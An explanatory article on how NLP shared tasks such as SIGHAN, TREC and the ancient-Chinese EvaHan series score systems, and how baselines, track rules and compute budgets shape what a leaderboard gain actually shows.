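# Shared tasks as evaluation instruments: how baselines, rules and budgets shape what AI systems are judged to achieve

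## What a shared task is and how it produces a score

A shared task is a research competition in which teams build systems for one defined problem, run them on common data and submit the output to organisers, who score every entry in the same way. The format is most common in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, where it is also called a challenge, evaluation campaign or bakeoff. Typical problems include translating news articles, finding company names in a report and picking out the documents that answer a query. The results usually appear on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems by score. People inside and outside the field cite leaderboards as evidence of what AI systems can do. How well a leaderboard supports such claims depends on factors it seldom shows, such as each team's training data and computing power.

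There are many of these competitions. In *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021) counted 67 at three major conferences in 2020. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026) lists 527 papers by participants in three long-running series between 2023 and 2025: SemEval (word and sentence meaning), TREC (document search) and WMT (machine translation).

### One competition from start to finish

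EvaHan, a competition on ancient Chinese that a group at Nanjing Normal University first ran in 2022, follows the usual sequence. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so software that analyses a classical text must first decide where each word begins and ends, a step called word segmentation. The 2022 task combined this with part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on. *The First International Ancient Chinese Word Segmentation and POS Tagging Bakeoff* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' overview paper, describes the procedure.

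The organisers started from written guidelines for what counts as one word and which tag it takes. Software annotated the texts first, and experts in ancient Chinese corrected its output by hand. The organisers released the training data, about 166,000 words from the chronicle *Zuozhuan*, on 20 December 2021. On 31 March 2022 the teams received two test sets containing only characters and punctuation, and they had a week to return their results. One set was further text from *Zuozhuan*. The other was a blind test set, meaning its correct answers stay hidden until submissions close. It came from two different histories, the *Shiji* and the *Zizhitongjian*, and nobody outside the organising team had seen the annotated version.

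A run is one set of outputs that a team submits for scoring, and a team may submit several. Fourteen teams submitted 55 runs. Four runs had formatting faults, which the organisers repaired, and two arrived late. A scoring program compared every run with the experts' annotation, called the "gold standard". The organisers ranked the runs in four tables, one for each combination of test set and resource rules. Afterwards they released the gold standard and published the overview paper at a workshop in Marseille that June.

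### Scoring one sentence

One sample sentence from Li and colleagues is 亟請於武公，公弗許。, roughly "she repeatedly asked Duke Wu, and the duke refused". The gold segmentation, 亟/請/於/武公/，/公/弗/許/。, has nine tokens, since punctuation marks count as words. If a system's only error is to split 武公, "Duke Wu", in two, it outputs ten tokens, eight of which match the gold.

- Precision, the share of the output that is correct: 8 / 10 = 0.80
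- Recall, the share of the correct answers that the system found: 8 / 9 = 0.889
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.80 × 0.889 / (0.80 + 0.889) = 0.842

Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, describe precision as a guard against errors of commission and recall as a guard against errors of omission. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, stays close to the lower one. A name-finder that returned one correct name from an article containing fifty would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02. The ordinary average would be 0.51, but F1 would be 0.04. A segmentation system has less room to raise one measure while lowering the other, because it must assign every character to a token and a misplaced boundary lowers both. If the system had instead merged 弗 and 許, it would have output eight tokens with seven correct, for an F1 of 0.824.

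For tagging, a token counts as correct only if its boundaries and its tag both match. If the system that split 武公 also mislabelled the verb 請, its tagging F1 would drop to 0.737 and its segmentation F1 would stay at 0.842. EvaHan ranked systems by tagging F1.

The segmentation 武/公 counts as a mistake because the guidelines treat the duke's title as a single name, even though 公 stands alone as a word two tokens later. Sproat and Emerson (2003), in *The First International Chinese Word Segmentation Bakeoff*, faced the same question in modern Chinese. An earlier contest in mainland China had accepted "Mao Zedong" either as one word or as surname plus given name. They allowed no such leniency because they considered strict scoring against one standard more objective. An F1 score of this kind therefore measures agreement with a particular set of annotation rules, and another defensible set would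 give a different score.

### Reference scores, tracks and budgets

Whether 0.842 is a good score depends on how hard the text is, so organisers usually supply a baseline, a reference system that readers can compare the entries with. Sproat and Emerson's baseline was a simple program that scans each sentence from the left, repeatedly taking the longest word that fits from a dictionary of all the words in the training data. If the dictionary lacked 武公, such a program would make exactly the error in the example. Sproat and Emerson also ran the program with a dictionary of the words in the test set, which entrants don't have, and called this a "cheating" experiment. The resulting score is a topline. A cleverer method with the same dictionary could still score higher, by resolving ambiguities that the longest-match rule gets wrong.

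Their contest used four corpora, each with its own segmentation standard:

| Corpus | Test words absent from training data | Baseline F1 | Best entry without outside data, F1 | Topline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia Sinica | 2.2% | 0.915 | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| Penn Chinese Treebank | 18.1% | 0.725 | 0.881 | 0.985 |
| City University of Hong Kong | 7.1% | 0.867 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Beijing University | 6.9% | 0.867 | 0.951 | 0.995 |

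The highest score in the table, 0.961, is less than five points above dictionary lookup, while the lowest winning score, 0.881, is almost sixteen points above its own dictionary lookup baseline. Comparing the two winners by raw F1 would therefore make the smaller improvement look like the larger achievement.

The table covers only the closed track, which limits the data or models entrants may use. An open track has few limits or none. WMT calls the two "constrained" and "unconstrained", and EvaHan calls them closed and open "modalities". The meaning of "closed" has also changed. In 2003, entrants in the closed track could use only the training corpus. In 2022, EvaHan's closed modality allowed one language model already trained on a very large library of traditional Chinese texts, so a "closed" entry could draw on far more text than the organisers' training set.

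A budget is a limit on computing hardware, running time, money, model size or training data. EvaHan's 2022 rules restricted data, features and pretrained models but did not limit hardware or running time. Such limits matter more with large language models than they used to. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that entries on the same hidden test can differ in prompting conventions, tool use and compute, which makes the comparison uneven unless the rules are strict about them.

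Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. EvaHan's *Zuozhuan* test set carried this risk because the Linguistic Data Consortium, a distributor of language data, had already published it with its annotation. The rules forbade teams to train on it, but teams submitted outputs rather than software, so the organisers largely had to trust them to comply. A blind test set avoids the problem only until the organisers release it. After that, anyone can train on it, either deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the web.

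### Where the format came from

Hidden test data and neutral scoring were introduced in response to distrust of AI research. By the 1980s American funders had largely given up on AI, and the engineer John Pierce had accused speech researchers of living off "glamour" and "deceit". *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) describes how government programmes protected themselves when they resumed in the mid-1980s. The sponsors published a detailed evaluation plan before any work began. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the scoring software and released it at the outset. Researchers received training and development data but not the final test data, and they had to explain their methods to one another when the results came out.

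*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) names Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as the central figures. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Wayne recruited NIST to curate shared speech data and judged his programme by how well systems recognised that speech. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) identifies the important change as DARPA's shift in ambition from grand claims about general intelligence to concrete learning problems with unseen test data. That shift matters when people cite a shared-task result as evidence of general intelligence.

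The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), which a US Navy laboratory began in 1987, applied the approach to extracting facts from text. Only groups that took part in the evaluation could attend. The first meeting had no formal scoring. By the second, in 1989, the task was to fill in a ten-slot form about each naval engagement in a message, and the organisers had worked out how to measure recall and precision for it. In 1993 one task had 47 slots, most participants spent six months on their systems, and the best system reached 57% recall and 64% precision. Grishman and Sundheim report in *Message Understanding Conference* that people were uneasy afterwards because much of the work had gone into the particular task and it was unclear how far the underlying technology had advanced.

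TREC began in 1992 with two gigabytes of text and 50 search topics, according to NIST's *A Brief History of TREC*. Judging every document against every topic would have been impractical, so judging follows submission. NIST's *About TREC* describes how participants send in their top-ranked documents, which NIST then pools and has people judge. The answer key therefore depends partly on who enters, because a relevant document that no system retrieves may never be judged. TREC also asked for "runs" in response to a common set of queries, and Escalante and Kruchinina (2023) find in *Academic Competitions* that this model is still popular among text evaluations.

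SIGHAN, the special interest group on Chinese language processing, held the first international contest in Chinese segmentation in 2003. Sproat and Emerson write that it was needed because research groups tested on corpora of their own choosing, at least four segmentation standards were in use, and nobody could tell from the literature which systems were better. EvaHan's scoring program comes from the 2008 SIGHAN contest.

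Liberman gives several reasons for the format's success. Funders could see progress from year to year. Automatic, public scoring let researchers measure every small change, and people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Common data and shared methods also created a community that groups joined without funding. Some researchers nevertheless hated the format and compared it to being back in first grade.

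Zaghouani (2026) argues in *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* that, besides ranking systems, a shared task makes a community agree, at least for the time being, on what the problem is and how to measure it. In CheckThat!, a series on fact-checking, annotators had to mark which claims were worth checking. Their disagreements involved different ideas of whether a claim deserved checking because it was important, because it was verifiable, or because a certain audience was likely to believe it. Teams had to argue this out before a score could mean anything. Zaghouani is less happy with his own group's record as an entrant. Between 2023 and 2025 it entered many Arabic shared tasks and produced many papers, several of them exercises in adapting an existing model to one more dataset.

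### What participants say about it

The best evidence on how researchers view shared tasks is the survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues. It ran online and anonymously from April to June 2017. It had 30 questions, most on four-point scales, and drew 175 responses. Eight respondents did not know what a shared task was, which left 167 for the analysis. Of these, 138 had taken part in a shared task to some degree and 65 had organised one.

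Respondents praised the sense of belonging to a research community, the exchange of ideas and data, and the steep but useful learning curve. Some valued the chance to publish methods that had failed, which is hard to do elsewhere. Respondents also complained that organisers had changed the metric or the annotation partway through, released data late or left queries unanswered. In one case, the test data differed from the training data through carelessness. Another complaint was that some high-scoring teams would not share code or even describe their systems.

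Several of the survey's figures affect what a ranking means. About 66% of respondents tended to tune their systems to the evaluation metric rather than to any real application, and 40% said they always did. Most (81%) agreed that well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage. About 70% leaned towards reporting positive results over negative ones, and 64% saw a lack of replicability in some shared tasks. Even so, 62% were satisfied with how the community runs shared tasks. The respondents selected themselves, the scales had no "not sure" option, and the answers predate large language models, so the percentages are a rough guide to opinion among people who cared enough to reply.

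The authors used the respondents' answers to build a checklist for organisers under four headings: transparency, reporting and replicability, system ranking, and metrics. It covers whether organisers and annotators may compete, whether the task is open or closed, whether the timeline is realistic, whether teams must release code and list their data, whether low-ranked teams may stay anonymous, and whether the metrics are public from the first announcement. It does not mention baselines, and it has no item on computing power, although four in five respondents thought resources gave some teams an unfair advantage and at least one asked that system descriptions include the resources used.

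### Three readings of a result

People draw at least three different conclusions from the same line of a results table, and each needs its own support.

The most modest claim is that this run scored 0.842 on this test set. For that to hold, the answers must have stayed hidden, the team must have followed the rules, and the gold annotation must be sound. The last condition fails more often than one might expect. A participant in the 2003 contest noticed that the Penn corpus segmented "20th century" as two words throughout the training data but as one word in the test data, so a system that followed the training data lost points. Outsiders who want to check the score also need the outputs and the scoring program.

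Showing that one method is better than another takes much more evidence. Two entries usually differ in several ways, such as dictionaries, pretrained models, hardware and weeks of tuning, and nobody can tell from the ranking which of these made the difference. The teams need equal resources, or someone has to remove one component at a time and score the system again. The gap in scores also has to be larger than chance differences between samples of test sentences would produce. The order should also hold on different data, which in 2003 it did not. On the closed track, the entry from the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing came first of five on the Penn corpus and first of eight on the Beijing University corpus, but last of five on Academia Sinica and last of four on Hong Kong. Sproat and Emerson concluded that there was no single best system, and they declined to say which approach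 looked most promising.

The most ambitious conclusion is that the system has the ability the task is named after, such as segmenting Chinese or understanding an argument. Evidence for this has to come from outside the test set, for example from texts in other genres and periods, inputs altered so that shortcuts stop working, or results from actual use. Sproat and Emerson warned that a system could do very well in their contest and poorly on texts in another register, and that they had not tested very short strings, such as search queries. Church and Hestness report that their colleague Jack Godfrey had observed a large gap between scores in academic bake-offs and performance on the tasks that sponsors care about. They also distrust claims of human parity. Part-of-speech taggers disagree with human annotators about as often as annotators disagree with one another, but the taggers make mistakes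 that no person would make, and both kinds of disagreement count the same in the score.

A shared-task score is even weaker evidence of general capability, meaning ability that holds across tasks, data and conditions beyond those tested. Organisers normally announce the task and its format well in advance, so a strong result may reflect months of engineering for a known target. *LLM Olympiad* considers this legitimate because shared tasks exist to measure adaptation to a specific problem. To measure broad preparedness, it argues for a sealed exam whose problems no entrant knows in advance.

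## EvaHan: what it meant to beat the baseline, 2022 to 2026

EvaHan has taken place every year since 2022, each time with a different problem in processing ancient Chinese. Groups at Nanjing Normal University and Nanjing Agricultural University run it alongside larger language-technology conferences. The *EvaHan 2026* task page, on the website of the LT4HALA workshop for historical languages, lists the editions so far. Each edition had a baseline, but the organisers chose a different kind of system almost every time, so the baseline was harder to beat in some years than in others.

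| Edition | Task | Teams | Baseline | Pretrained model allowed in the closed track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Marseille | Word segmentation and part-of-speech tagging | 14 | Dictionary lookup | SikuRoBERTa |
| 2023, Macau | Translation into modern Chinese and English | 9 | Small translation model trained from scratch | SikuRoBERTa and two encoders for the modern languages |
| 2024, Turin | Sentence division and punctuation | 6 | XunziALLM | XunziALLM |
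| 2025, New Mexico | Finding names, places, dates and medical terms | 13 | SikuRoBERTa with added layers | GujiRoBERTa |
| 2026, Mallorca | Reading page images and analysing their layout | 13 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

SikuRoBERTa and GujiRoBERTa are encoders, neural networks that turn each character of a text into a list of numbers reflecting its context. They produce no labels until someone trains further layers on top. XunziALLM, a large language model for classical Chinese, generates text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general model with seven billion parameters that takes images as well as text.

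In the first two editions, closed-track entrants could start from a pretrained model, but the baseline had none. In 2024 and 2026, entrants and the baseline had the same model, and in 2025 the entrants had a newer one than the baseline.

### 2022: a dictionary and no context

The segmentation baseline was left-to-right maximum matching, the dictionary lookup that Sproat and Emerson had used in 2003. On the sample sentence 亟請於武公，公弗許。 it works like this:

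1. The program collects every word in the training data into a dictionary.
2. It starts at the first character, 亟, and looks for the longest dictionary word that begins there. If only 亟 itself qualifies, it outputs 亟.
3. It moves to the next unused character and repeats the search. At 武 the dictionary may contain both 武 and 武公, and the program takes the longer word.
4. Where no dictionary word fits, it outputs the single character and moves on.

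The program never revises a choice. In English, with the spaces removed, "the table down there" would come out as "theta bled own there", where all four words are in the dictionary but only "there" is correct.

Maximum matching therefore fails in two ways, and the published precision and recall show which one is more common. With the training vocabulary, precision on Test A (the *Zuozhuan* text) was 84.98 and recall 89.20, on EvaHan's scale of 0 to 100. Recall was higher because the program split unknown words into single characters and so output about 5% too many words. The topline used the same program with the test set's own vocabulary. Its precision was 99.04 and its recall 98.20, so it output slightly too few words. Most of the remaining errors were "theta" errors, where the program took a character from the next word.

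These are the F1 scores Li and colleagues published, with the best run on each track. Test B is the blind set from the two other histories.

| | Segmentation, Test A | Tagging, Test A | Segmentation, Test B | Tagging, Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.04 | 77.77 | 82.78 | 68.79 |
| Best closed run | 96.16 | 92.05 | 93.64 | 87.77 |
| Best open run | 96.34 | 92.56 | 95.03 | 89.47 |
| Topline | 98.62 | 91.37 | 97.79 | 89.14 |

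No run passed the topline in segmentation, but three closed runs on Test A passed it in tagging, two from Fudan University and one from Beijing Institute of Technology. The topline had a list of all the test words with their tags, but it could still make errors because the reference tagger gave each word its most frequent tag every time the word occurred. If a word had two equally frequent tags, the tagger chose the most common tag overall, and the baseline version did the same for unseen words. Neither version used the surrounding sentence to choose a tag. For example, the character 王 usually means "king" but can also be a verb, "to rule as king". If it appeared in the test set nine times as a noun and once as a verb, the topline would get the verb wrong even though its list contained both tags.

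The table lets us work out how much tagging accuracy the topline lost by ignoring context. Because a tag counts only if the word is correctly segmented, tagging F1 divided by segmentation F1 gives the share of correctly segmented words that also have the right tag. This share is 92.6% for the topline and 95.9% for Fudan's best closed run, which had a segmentation F1 of 96.03. Fudan's system segmented the text less accurately than the topline but more than made up for it in tagging. Beating a topline that ignores context was a real but modest achievement.

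Li and colleagues report gains over the baseline of 9.30 points in segmentation and 14.79 in tagging on Test A, both from open-track runs. The closed-track gains are 9.12 and 14.28. The difference is larger on Test B, where the reported gains are 12.25 and 20.68 and the closed-track gains are 10.86 and 18.98.

Even the closed-track gains combine the benefit of a pretrained model with the benefit of a team's own ideas. Every closed-track team could use SikuRoBERTa, which had been trained on the *Siku Quanshu*, a huge library of texts compiled under the Qing dynasty. The baseline was trained only on the task's training text. A gain of 14 points therefore includes whatever an ordinary SikuRoBERTa tagger would have gained, and the organisers did not publish a score for one. *The Uncertainty-based Retrieval Framework for Ancient Chinese CWS and POS* (2023) comes closer to separating the two. Its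 experiments include an off-the-shelf toolkit called Jiayan and SikuRoBERTa with a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that chooses the best sequence of labels for a whole sentence. The team then added its own components and measured the improvement at each stage.

Dictionary lookup was useful as a baseline only for exposing entries that had gone wrong. A late submission from Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications scored a tagging F1 of 61.39 on Test A, more than 16 points below the baseline. On Test B, both closed runs from Harbin Institute of Technology segmented the text worse than the dictionary did.

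### 2023: an undertrained baseline and a commercial topline

The second contest also had a baseline and a topline, but both were unlike those of 2022. In *EvaHan2023*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) ranked translations by BLEU, which measures how many short sequences in a translation also occur in a reference translation. Their baseline was a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern translation systems. It scored 8.96 on translation into modern Chinese, in traditional characters. All seven closed runs more than doubled that score, with results between 20.77 and 26.76.

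A gap that wide suggests a problem with the baseline. Pretrained encoders explain some of the gap, since most closed entries used one. But the organisers described Beijing Institute of Technology's entry as a Transformer with some extra data processing, and it scored 21.95. The team had made additional training pairs by translating the modern half of the corpus back into ancient Chinese. The organisers had trained their own model for only three rounds on 300,000 sentence pairs. With proper training, the same kind of network would probably have scored far above 8.96, reducing the closed runs' margin from twelve points or more to a few.

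For English, the organisers trained the baseline on 5,899 sentence pairs, which they considered too few for a Transformer. It scored 0.89 BLEU, and the best closed entry scored 1.11. That is a 25% relative improvement, but a BLEU score near 1 means the output has almost nothing in common with the reference.

The topline was Baidu's online translator for classical Chinese, a commercial product built with the company's own data, whereas the 2022 topline had been a simple method with privileged information. A research team could reasonably hope to beat Baidu's translator, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong did, scoring 26.76 against 24.97. When the organisers scored the translations in simplified characters, an open-track entry from South China University of Technology, built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, reached 29.68 against Baidu's 25.57.

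Baidu may have had privileged information after all, though indirectly. The test texts came from two books, *Houshan Tancong* and *Jin Lou Zi*. The organisers made the reference translations by running the texts through Baidu's translator and asking experts to correct the output, except for the modern Chinese references for *Jin Lou Zi*, which came from a published translation. BLEU rewards shared wording, so any Baidu phrase that the experts left alone counted in Baidu's favour. The size of this effect is unclear. On English, where every reference had started as Baidu output, Baidu scored 12.35 and Google's general translator 10.78, so the advantage was not overwhelming unless Google's translator was otherwise much better.

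The same procedure may have affected the entrants' scores. The winning closed system scored 36.14 on *Houshan Tancong* and 19.96 on *Jin Lou Zi*. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the different literary styles of two dynasties. Another possible cause is that corrected machine output resembles other machine output more closely than a scholar's translation does.

### 2024: the baseline as the entrants' own starting point

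LT4HALA announced on its website that the baseline for the punctuation contest would be SikuRoBERTa with two added layers, trained on the contest data. *Overview of EvaHan2024* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports a different baseline, XunziALLM, which was the only pretrained model that closed-track teams could use. The paper does not state whether XunziALLM was trained on the task first.

This made the comparison more informative than in the first two years. Since the baseline and the entries shared a model, a gain had to come from what the teams did with it, such as further training, better prompts or repairs to the output. On Test A, which consisted of four unpublished texts, the figures were:

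| Punctuation, Test A | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XunziALLM baseline | 73.52 | 52.22 | 61.06 |
| Best closed run (Midu, a Beijing company) | 78.81 | 72.07 | 75.29 |
| Gain | 5.29 | 19.85 | 14.23 |

Most of the gain is in recall. Human editors had put 9,673 punctuation marks in these texts. The precision and recall scores imply that the baseline inserted only about 6,900, while Midu's system inserted about 8,800. The pattern is stronger in sentence division, which counts only where the breaks fall. The best precision on that task was just 0.58 points above the baseline's, while the best recall was 20.6 points above it. The baseline's breaks were already fairly accurate, but it left too many out. The teams' main achievement was to make the model punctuate more thoroughly. This is useful, but a reader who saw only "14 points above the baseline" might think the systems handled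 classical grammar much better.

The gain was also smaller on text the model had seen in pretraining. Test B was the *Zuozhuan*, which is part of the *Siku Quanshu* and so was in the pretraining data. The baseline scored 75.50 on it, and the best run scored 6.93 points higher.

Li and colleagues conclude that large language models outperform traditional models on this task. The SikuRoBERTa system announced on the website would have tested that claim directly, but the baseline changed, and the published results contain no score for that system.

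### 2025: an older encoder against a newer one

In 2025 the organisers returned to the design they had announced the year before. The task was named entity recognition, which means finding certain types of expression in a text, such as people, places and dates. In the baseline, SikuRoBERTa encoded the characters, a BiLSTM (a network that reads a sequence in both directions) combined information from neighbouring positions, and a CRF chose the labels. Closed-track entrants, however, received GujiRoBERTa, which was trained on the *Siku Quanshu* and a second large collection, Daizhige. *Logits-Constrained Framework with RoBERTa for Ancient Chinese NER* (2025), a system paper from the contest, describes GujiRoBERTa as a fine-tuned version of SikuRoBERTa.

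The best closed entry, from Renmin University and Midu, beat the baseline by 3.56 points on Test A and 2.78 on Test B, both drawn from historical works, and by 12.1 on Test C, drawn from medical books. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of EvaHan2025*, summarise this as an improvement of around 10 points, but that fairly describes only the medical result. The average gain over the three sets is 6.1 points.

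They write that some teams used innovative algorithms, but that the primary reason for the improvement was that GujiRoBERTa is better than SikuRoBERTa. If they are right, most of the margin over the baseline came from a model the organisers had supplied. *GRoWE* (Xia, 2025), the winning team's paper, reports an F1 of 86.79, 6.18 points above the baseline, and instead credits the model's architecture and the combination of several trained models. The winning system differed from the baseline in its encoder, its architecture and its use of several models, so its score doesn't show how much each contributed.

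A clean test would put both encoders into the same system with the same training. None of the contest papers discussed here reports one, but two come close. Zhang (2025), in *Simple Named Entity Recognition (NER) System with RoBERTa for Ancient Chinese*, combined GujiRoBERTa with an LSTM and a CRF and found improvements on almost all measures. Zhang presents the two added layers as part of the innovation, but the baseline already had both kinds, so the encoder is the most obvious difference. Lu and Lei (2025), in *Construction of NER Model in Ancient Chinese*, also built GujiRoBERTa into a BiLSTM-CRF system.

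Lu and Lei give averages, and their open-track average of 82.78 is exactly the mean of the University of Toronto's three open scores in the official results. (Their closed average is 0.2 points off Toronto's.) If they were the Toronto team, which seems very likely, the official tables supply something close to the missing experiment:

| Closed track, F1 | Baseline: SikuRoBERTa, BiLSTM, CRF | Toronto: GujiRoBERTa, BiLSTM, CRF | Best entry |
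|---|---|---|---|
| Test A: histories, six entity types | 81.48 | 81.18 | 85.04 |
| Test B: histories, three entity types | 87.50 | 88.68 | 90.28 |
| Test C: medical books, six entity types | 72.40 | 83.28 | 84.49 |

On the medical texts, a system with the baseline's design and the newer encoder closed nine-tenths of the gap between the baseline and the winner. On Test A, it did not improve on the baseline. The organisers' explanation therefore fits the large gain well but the two small ones poorly. Xia's account is more plausible for the histories, because most of the winner's lead over the baseline there is also a lead over Toronto. The evidence is still thin, because Lu and Lei describe their BiLSTM as deep and the two systems may have differed in unrecorded training details.

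The newer encoder helped most with medicine, which is a little surprising because Li and colleagues write that its pretraining data consisted mainly of historical works, with few medical texts. Perhaps those few were enough, or perhaps the baseline was poorly tuned for Test C. Nine of the ten closed entries beat the baseline on Test C, compared with seven on Test A and eight on Test B.

In the open track, entrants could replace the encoder. *Named Entity Recognition in Context* (2025), for instance, pretrained its own encoder, Pindola, and used a generative model to refine the background information supplied with each passage.

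### 2026: the same model and very large percentages

The fifth edition moved from text to images of pages. Tasks A and C required systems to transcribe printed and handwritten pages, and Task B required them to locate elements such as text blocks, pictures and seals. In the call for participation, *CFP*, Li promised roughly 5,000 to 10,000 training examples for each task.

As in 2024, the baseline and the closed entries shared a model. Meng (2026), in *A Parameter-Efficient and Data-Centric Framework for Ancient Chinese Text Recognition*, started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, corrected the images' orientation, added expert knowledge about page structure to the prompts, and trained a separate adapter for each task. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour while the original parameters stay fixed. On layout analysis, the system scored a Macro F1 of 0.4162 against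 the baseline's 0.1530, which Meng reports as a 172% improvement.

The relative gain of 172% is calculated correctly, since (0.4162 − 0.1530) / 0.1530 = 1.72, but it is so large mainly because the baseline was so low. The same change is 26 points on a 100-point scale, which means the system closed 31% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

Macro F1 makes low baselines likely because it is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each type of element, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. With four types, a system that went from missing every seal to an F1 of 0.8 on seals would gain 0.2 in Macro F1. If the system started at 0.153, that change alone would improve its score by 131%.

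On transcription the effect is reversed. The usual measure is the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and superfluous characters divided by the length of the correct text. Meng's system roughly halved the baseline's error rate on printed pages. The baseline's rate was apparently 0.0618, the figure Shu and Zhou (2026) use for comparison in *Multi-Task Learning Trade-offs in Vision–Language Models for Ancient Chinese OCR*. Halving it removes about three errors per hundred characters and raises accuracy from about 94% to 97%, a relative gain of 3%. For an editor correcting the transcription by hand, halving the errors may well be more useful than the 172%.

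Other entries show how much the layout baseline could be improved. Besides Macro F1, the organisers used mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a system's boxes closely match the correct ones and its confidence is highest where it is right. Shu and Zhou's mAP of 0.2802 was 39.6% above the baseline, which puts the baseline at about 0.20. Meng's 37% gain therefore corresponds to an mAP of about 0.275.

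Liang and Liu (2026), in *A Multi-Stage System for Ancient Chinese OCR and Layout Understanding*, scored 0.5118 on the official test set by using a specialised object detector to draw the boxes and the language model to reject false ones. *Overview of EvaHan2026* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 0.5941. A 37% improvement therefore covered less than a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the best system.

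*A Dual-Modality Framework for Ancient Document Layout Analysis and Text Recognition* (Fan, Hu and Ye, 2026) reports a Macro F1 of 0.7992, which is another point of comparison for 0.4162, although the paper describes its test data only as the EvaHan 2026 dataset. *Data-Centric Strategies for Ancient Chinese Text Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a still larger percentage improvement, a 258% increase in Macro F1 after the team corrected the layout annotations by hand. They measured it on a validation set, which teams use during development, so it isn't comparable with official test results.

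Meng concludes more broadly that building document structure and semantic constraints into a model is more effective than "simply scaling model parameters". The experiment cannot show this, because the baseline and the entry both had seven billion parameters. Testing the claim would require at least one larger model, trained in the same way as the baseline, to compare the effect of extra size with that of Meng's changes.

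It is also unclear which of those changes mattered. When Shu and Zhou trained Qwen2.5-VL on all the tasks together, its error rate on printed pages rose from 0.0618 to 0.1100. They attribute this to interference between the tasks. Meng's three separate adapters would have avoided that interference, so some of the success may be due to the adapters rather than to knowledge about documents.

*AnandaSky* (Brisson, Kahfy and colleagues, 2026) does compare models of different sizes. Its transcription model has a tenth of the baseline's parameters and reduced the error rate by 5.2% on prints and 12.1% on manuscripts. (These must be relative reductions, since the baseline error rate on manuscripts was only around 10%.) A small model can evidently beat a large one on this task. But Brisson and colleagues trained theirs on four million annotated lines, several hundred times the number of examples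 the organisers supplied for any one task, before adapting it to the contest data. The result is good evidence for the value of specialised data, but it doesn't show how well a larger model would have done with the same four million lines.

### Weak baselines in document retrieval

EvaHan changes its task every year, so the organisers can't use last year's winner as the next baseline. Researchers in document retrieval could have used earlier winners as baselines for many years, but mostly did not. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) collected the results that papers at two leading conferences had reported on TREC test collections between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant, yet scores showed little sign of rising over the decade. The baselines were frequently worse than the median system from the original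 TREC competition, and only a handful of the new methods beat the best automatic entry.

Each of those papers could be accurate about its own experiment, but gains over a weak system need not carry over to a strong one. A method that finds synonyms of the query words, for example, will help a system that lacks such a feature and may do nothing for a system that already has one. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, tested this and found that a significant improvement over a weak baseline was a poor predictor of improvement over a strong one, and that some techniques made the strong systems worse.

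Ten years after the original study, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) repeated it for neural networks in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*. On one much-used TREC collection they again found no upward trend, and the best published result was about a decade old. They then added five recent neural methods to a strong traditional system, and only one brought a significant improvement. Jimmy Lin, a co-author, published a recantation later the same year. By then, ranking methods based on BERT, the pretrained encoder from which RoBERTa and its Chinese descendants derive, had produced large gains even over strong baselines.

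## EvaHan: how track rules and test texts changed the ranking

EvaHan ranks closed-track and open-track entries separately, and each edition since 2024 has used two or three test sets. A team's rank depended on both choices. The closed-track rules were the same in 2022, 2024 and 2025 except for the name of the permitted model:

| | Closed track | Open track |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | No limit | No limit |
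| Pretrained model | One, named by the organisers | No limit |
| Training data | Official data only | No limit |
| Features | Only those derived from the official data | No limit |
| Manual correction | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Open-track teams had to declare everything they used. In 2022 and 2024, teams in both tracks had seven days to return their results after receiving the test texts, and in 2025 and 2026 they had six. The short window made it hard to cheat by annotating the texts by hand. Li and colleagues write in the 2024 overview that a scholar usually needs several months to punctuate a book of 200,000 characters. At that rate, one person would have needed weeks for the 50,000 characters of that year's Test A, though a group of experts could still have finished in time.

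No rule limited hardware, running time or the number of models in an entry.

### What the closed rules favoured

Closed-track teams all used the same model and training set, so they competed by making better use of both. The 2025 winner, from Renmin University and Midu, did this at almost every stage. Xia describes how the team first joined neighbouring sentences into passages of up to 120 characters, which turned 18,270 training sentences into 128,653 samples without outside data.

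The system then looked for names by examining pairs of characters, a method called W2NER. Most other systems label characters one at a time. In 使蒙驁攻魏, "sent Meng Ao to attack Wei", they would label 蒙 as the beginning of a person's name, 驁 as its end and 魏 as a one-character state. W2NER works differently:

1. GujiRoBERTa and a BiLSTM encode each character in its context.
2. Further layers classify every ordered pair of characters, 25 pairs in this sentence. One class means that the second character follows the first inside a name. Other classes mean that the pair forms the last and first characters of a name of a certain type.
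3. The program follows these links to read off the names. It finds that 驁 follows 蒙 and that 驁 and 蒙 close and open a person's name, so it outputs 蒙驁 as a person.

The team trained five such models, each on a different four-fifths of the data, and summed their scores for each pair before choosing a class. Training and running this combination, called an ensemble, takes about five times as much computation as using a single model.

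Xia also reports results for a single model, which scored 85.03 on Test A, 89.76 on Test B and 83.83 on Test C. The ensemble scored 85.04, 90.28 and 84.49. On these figures, the single model would also have come first on all three test sets, though it would have beaten Wuhan University by only 0.06 points on Test B.

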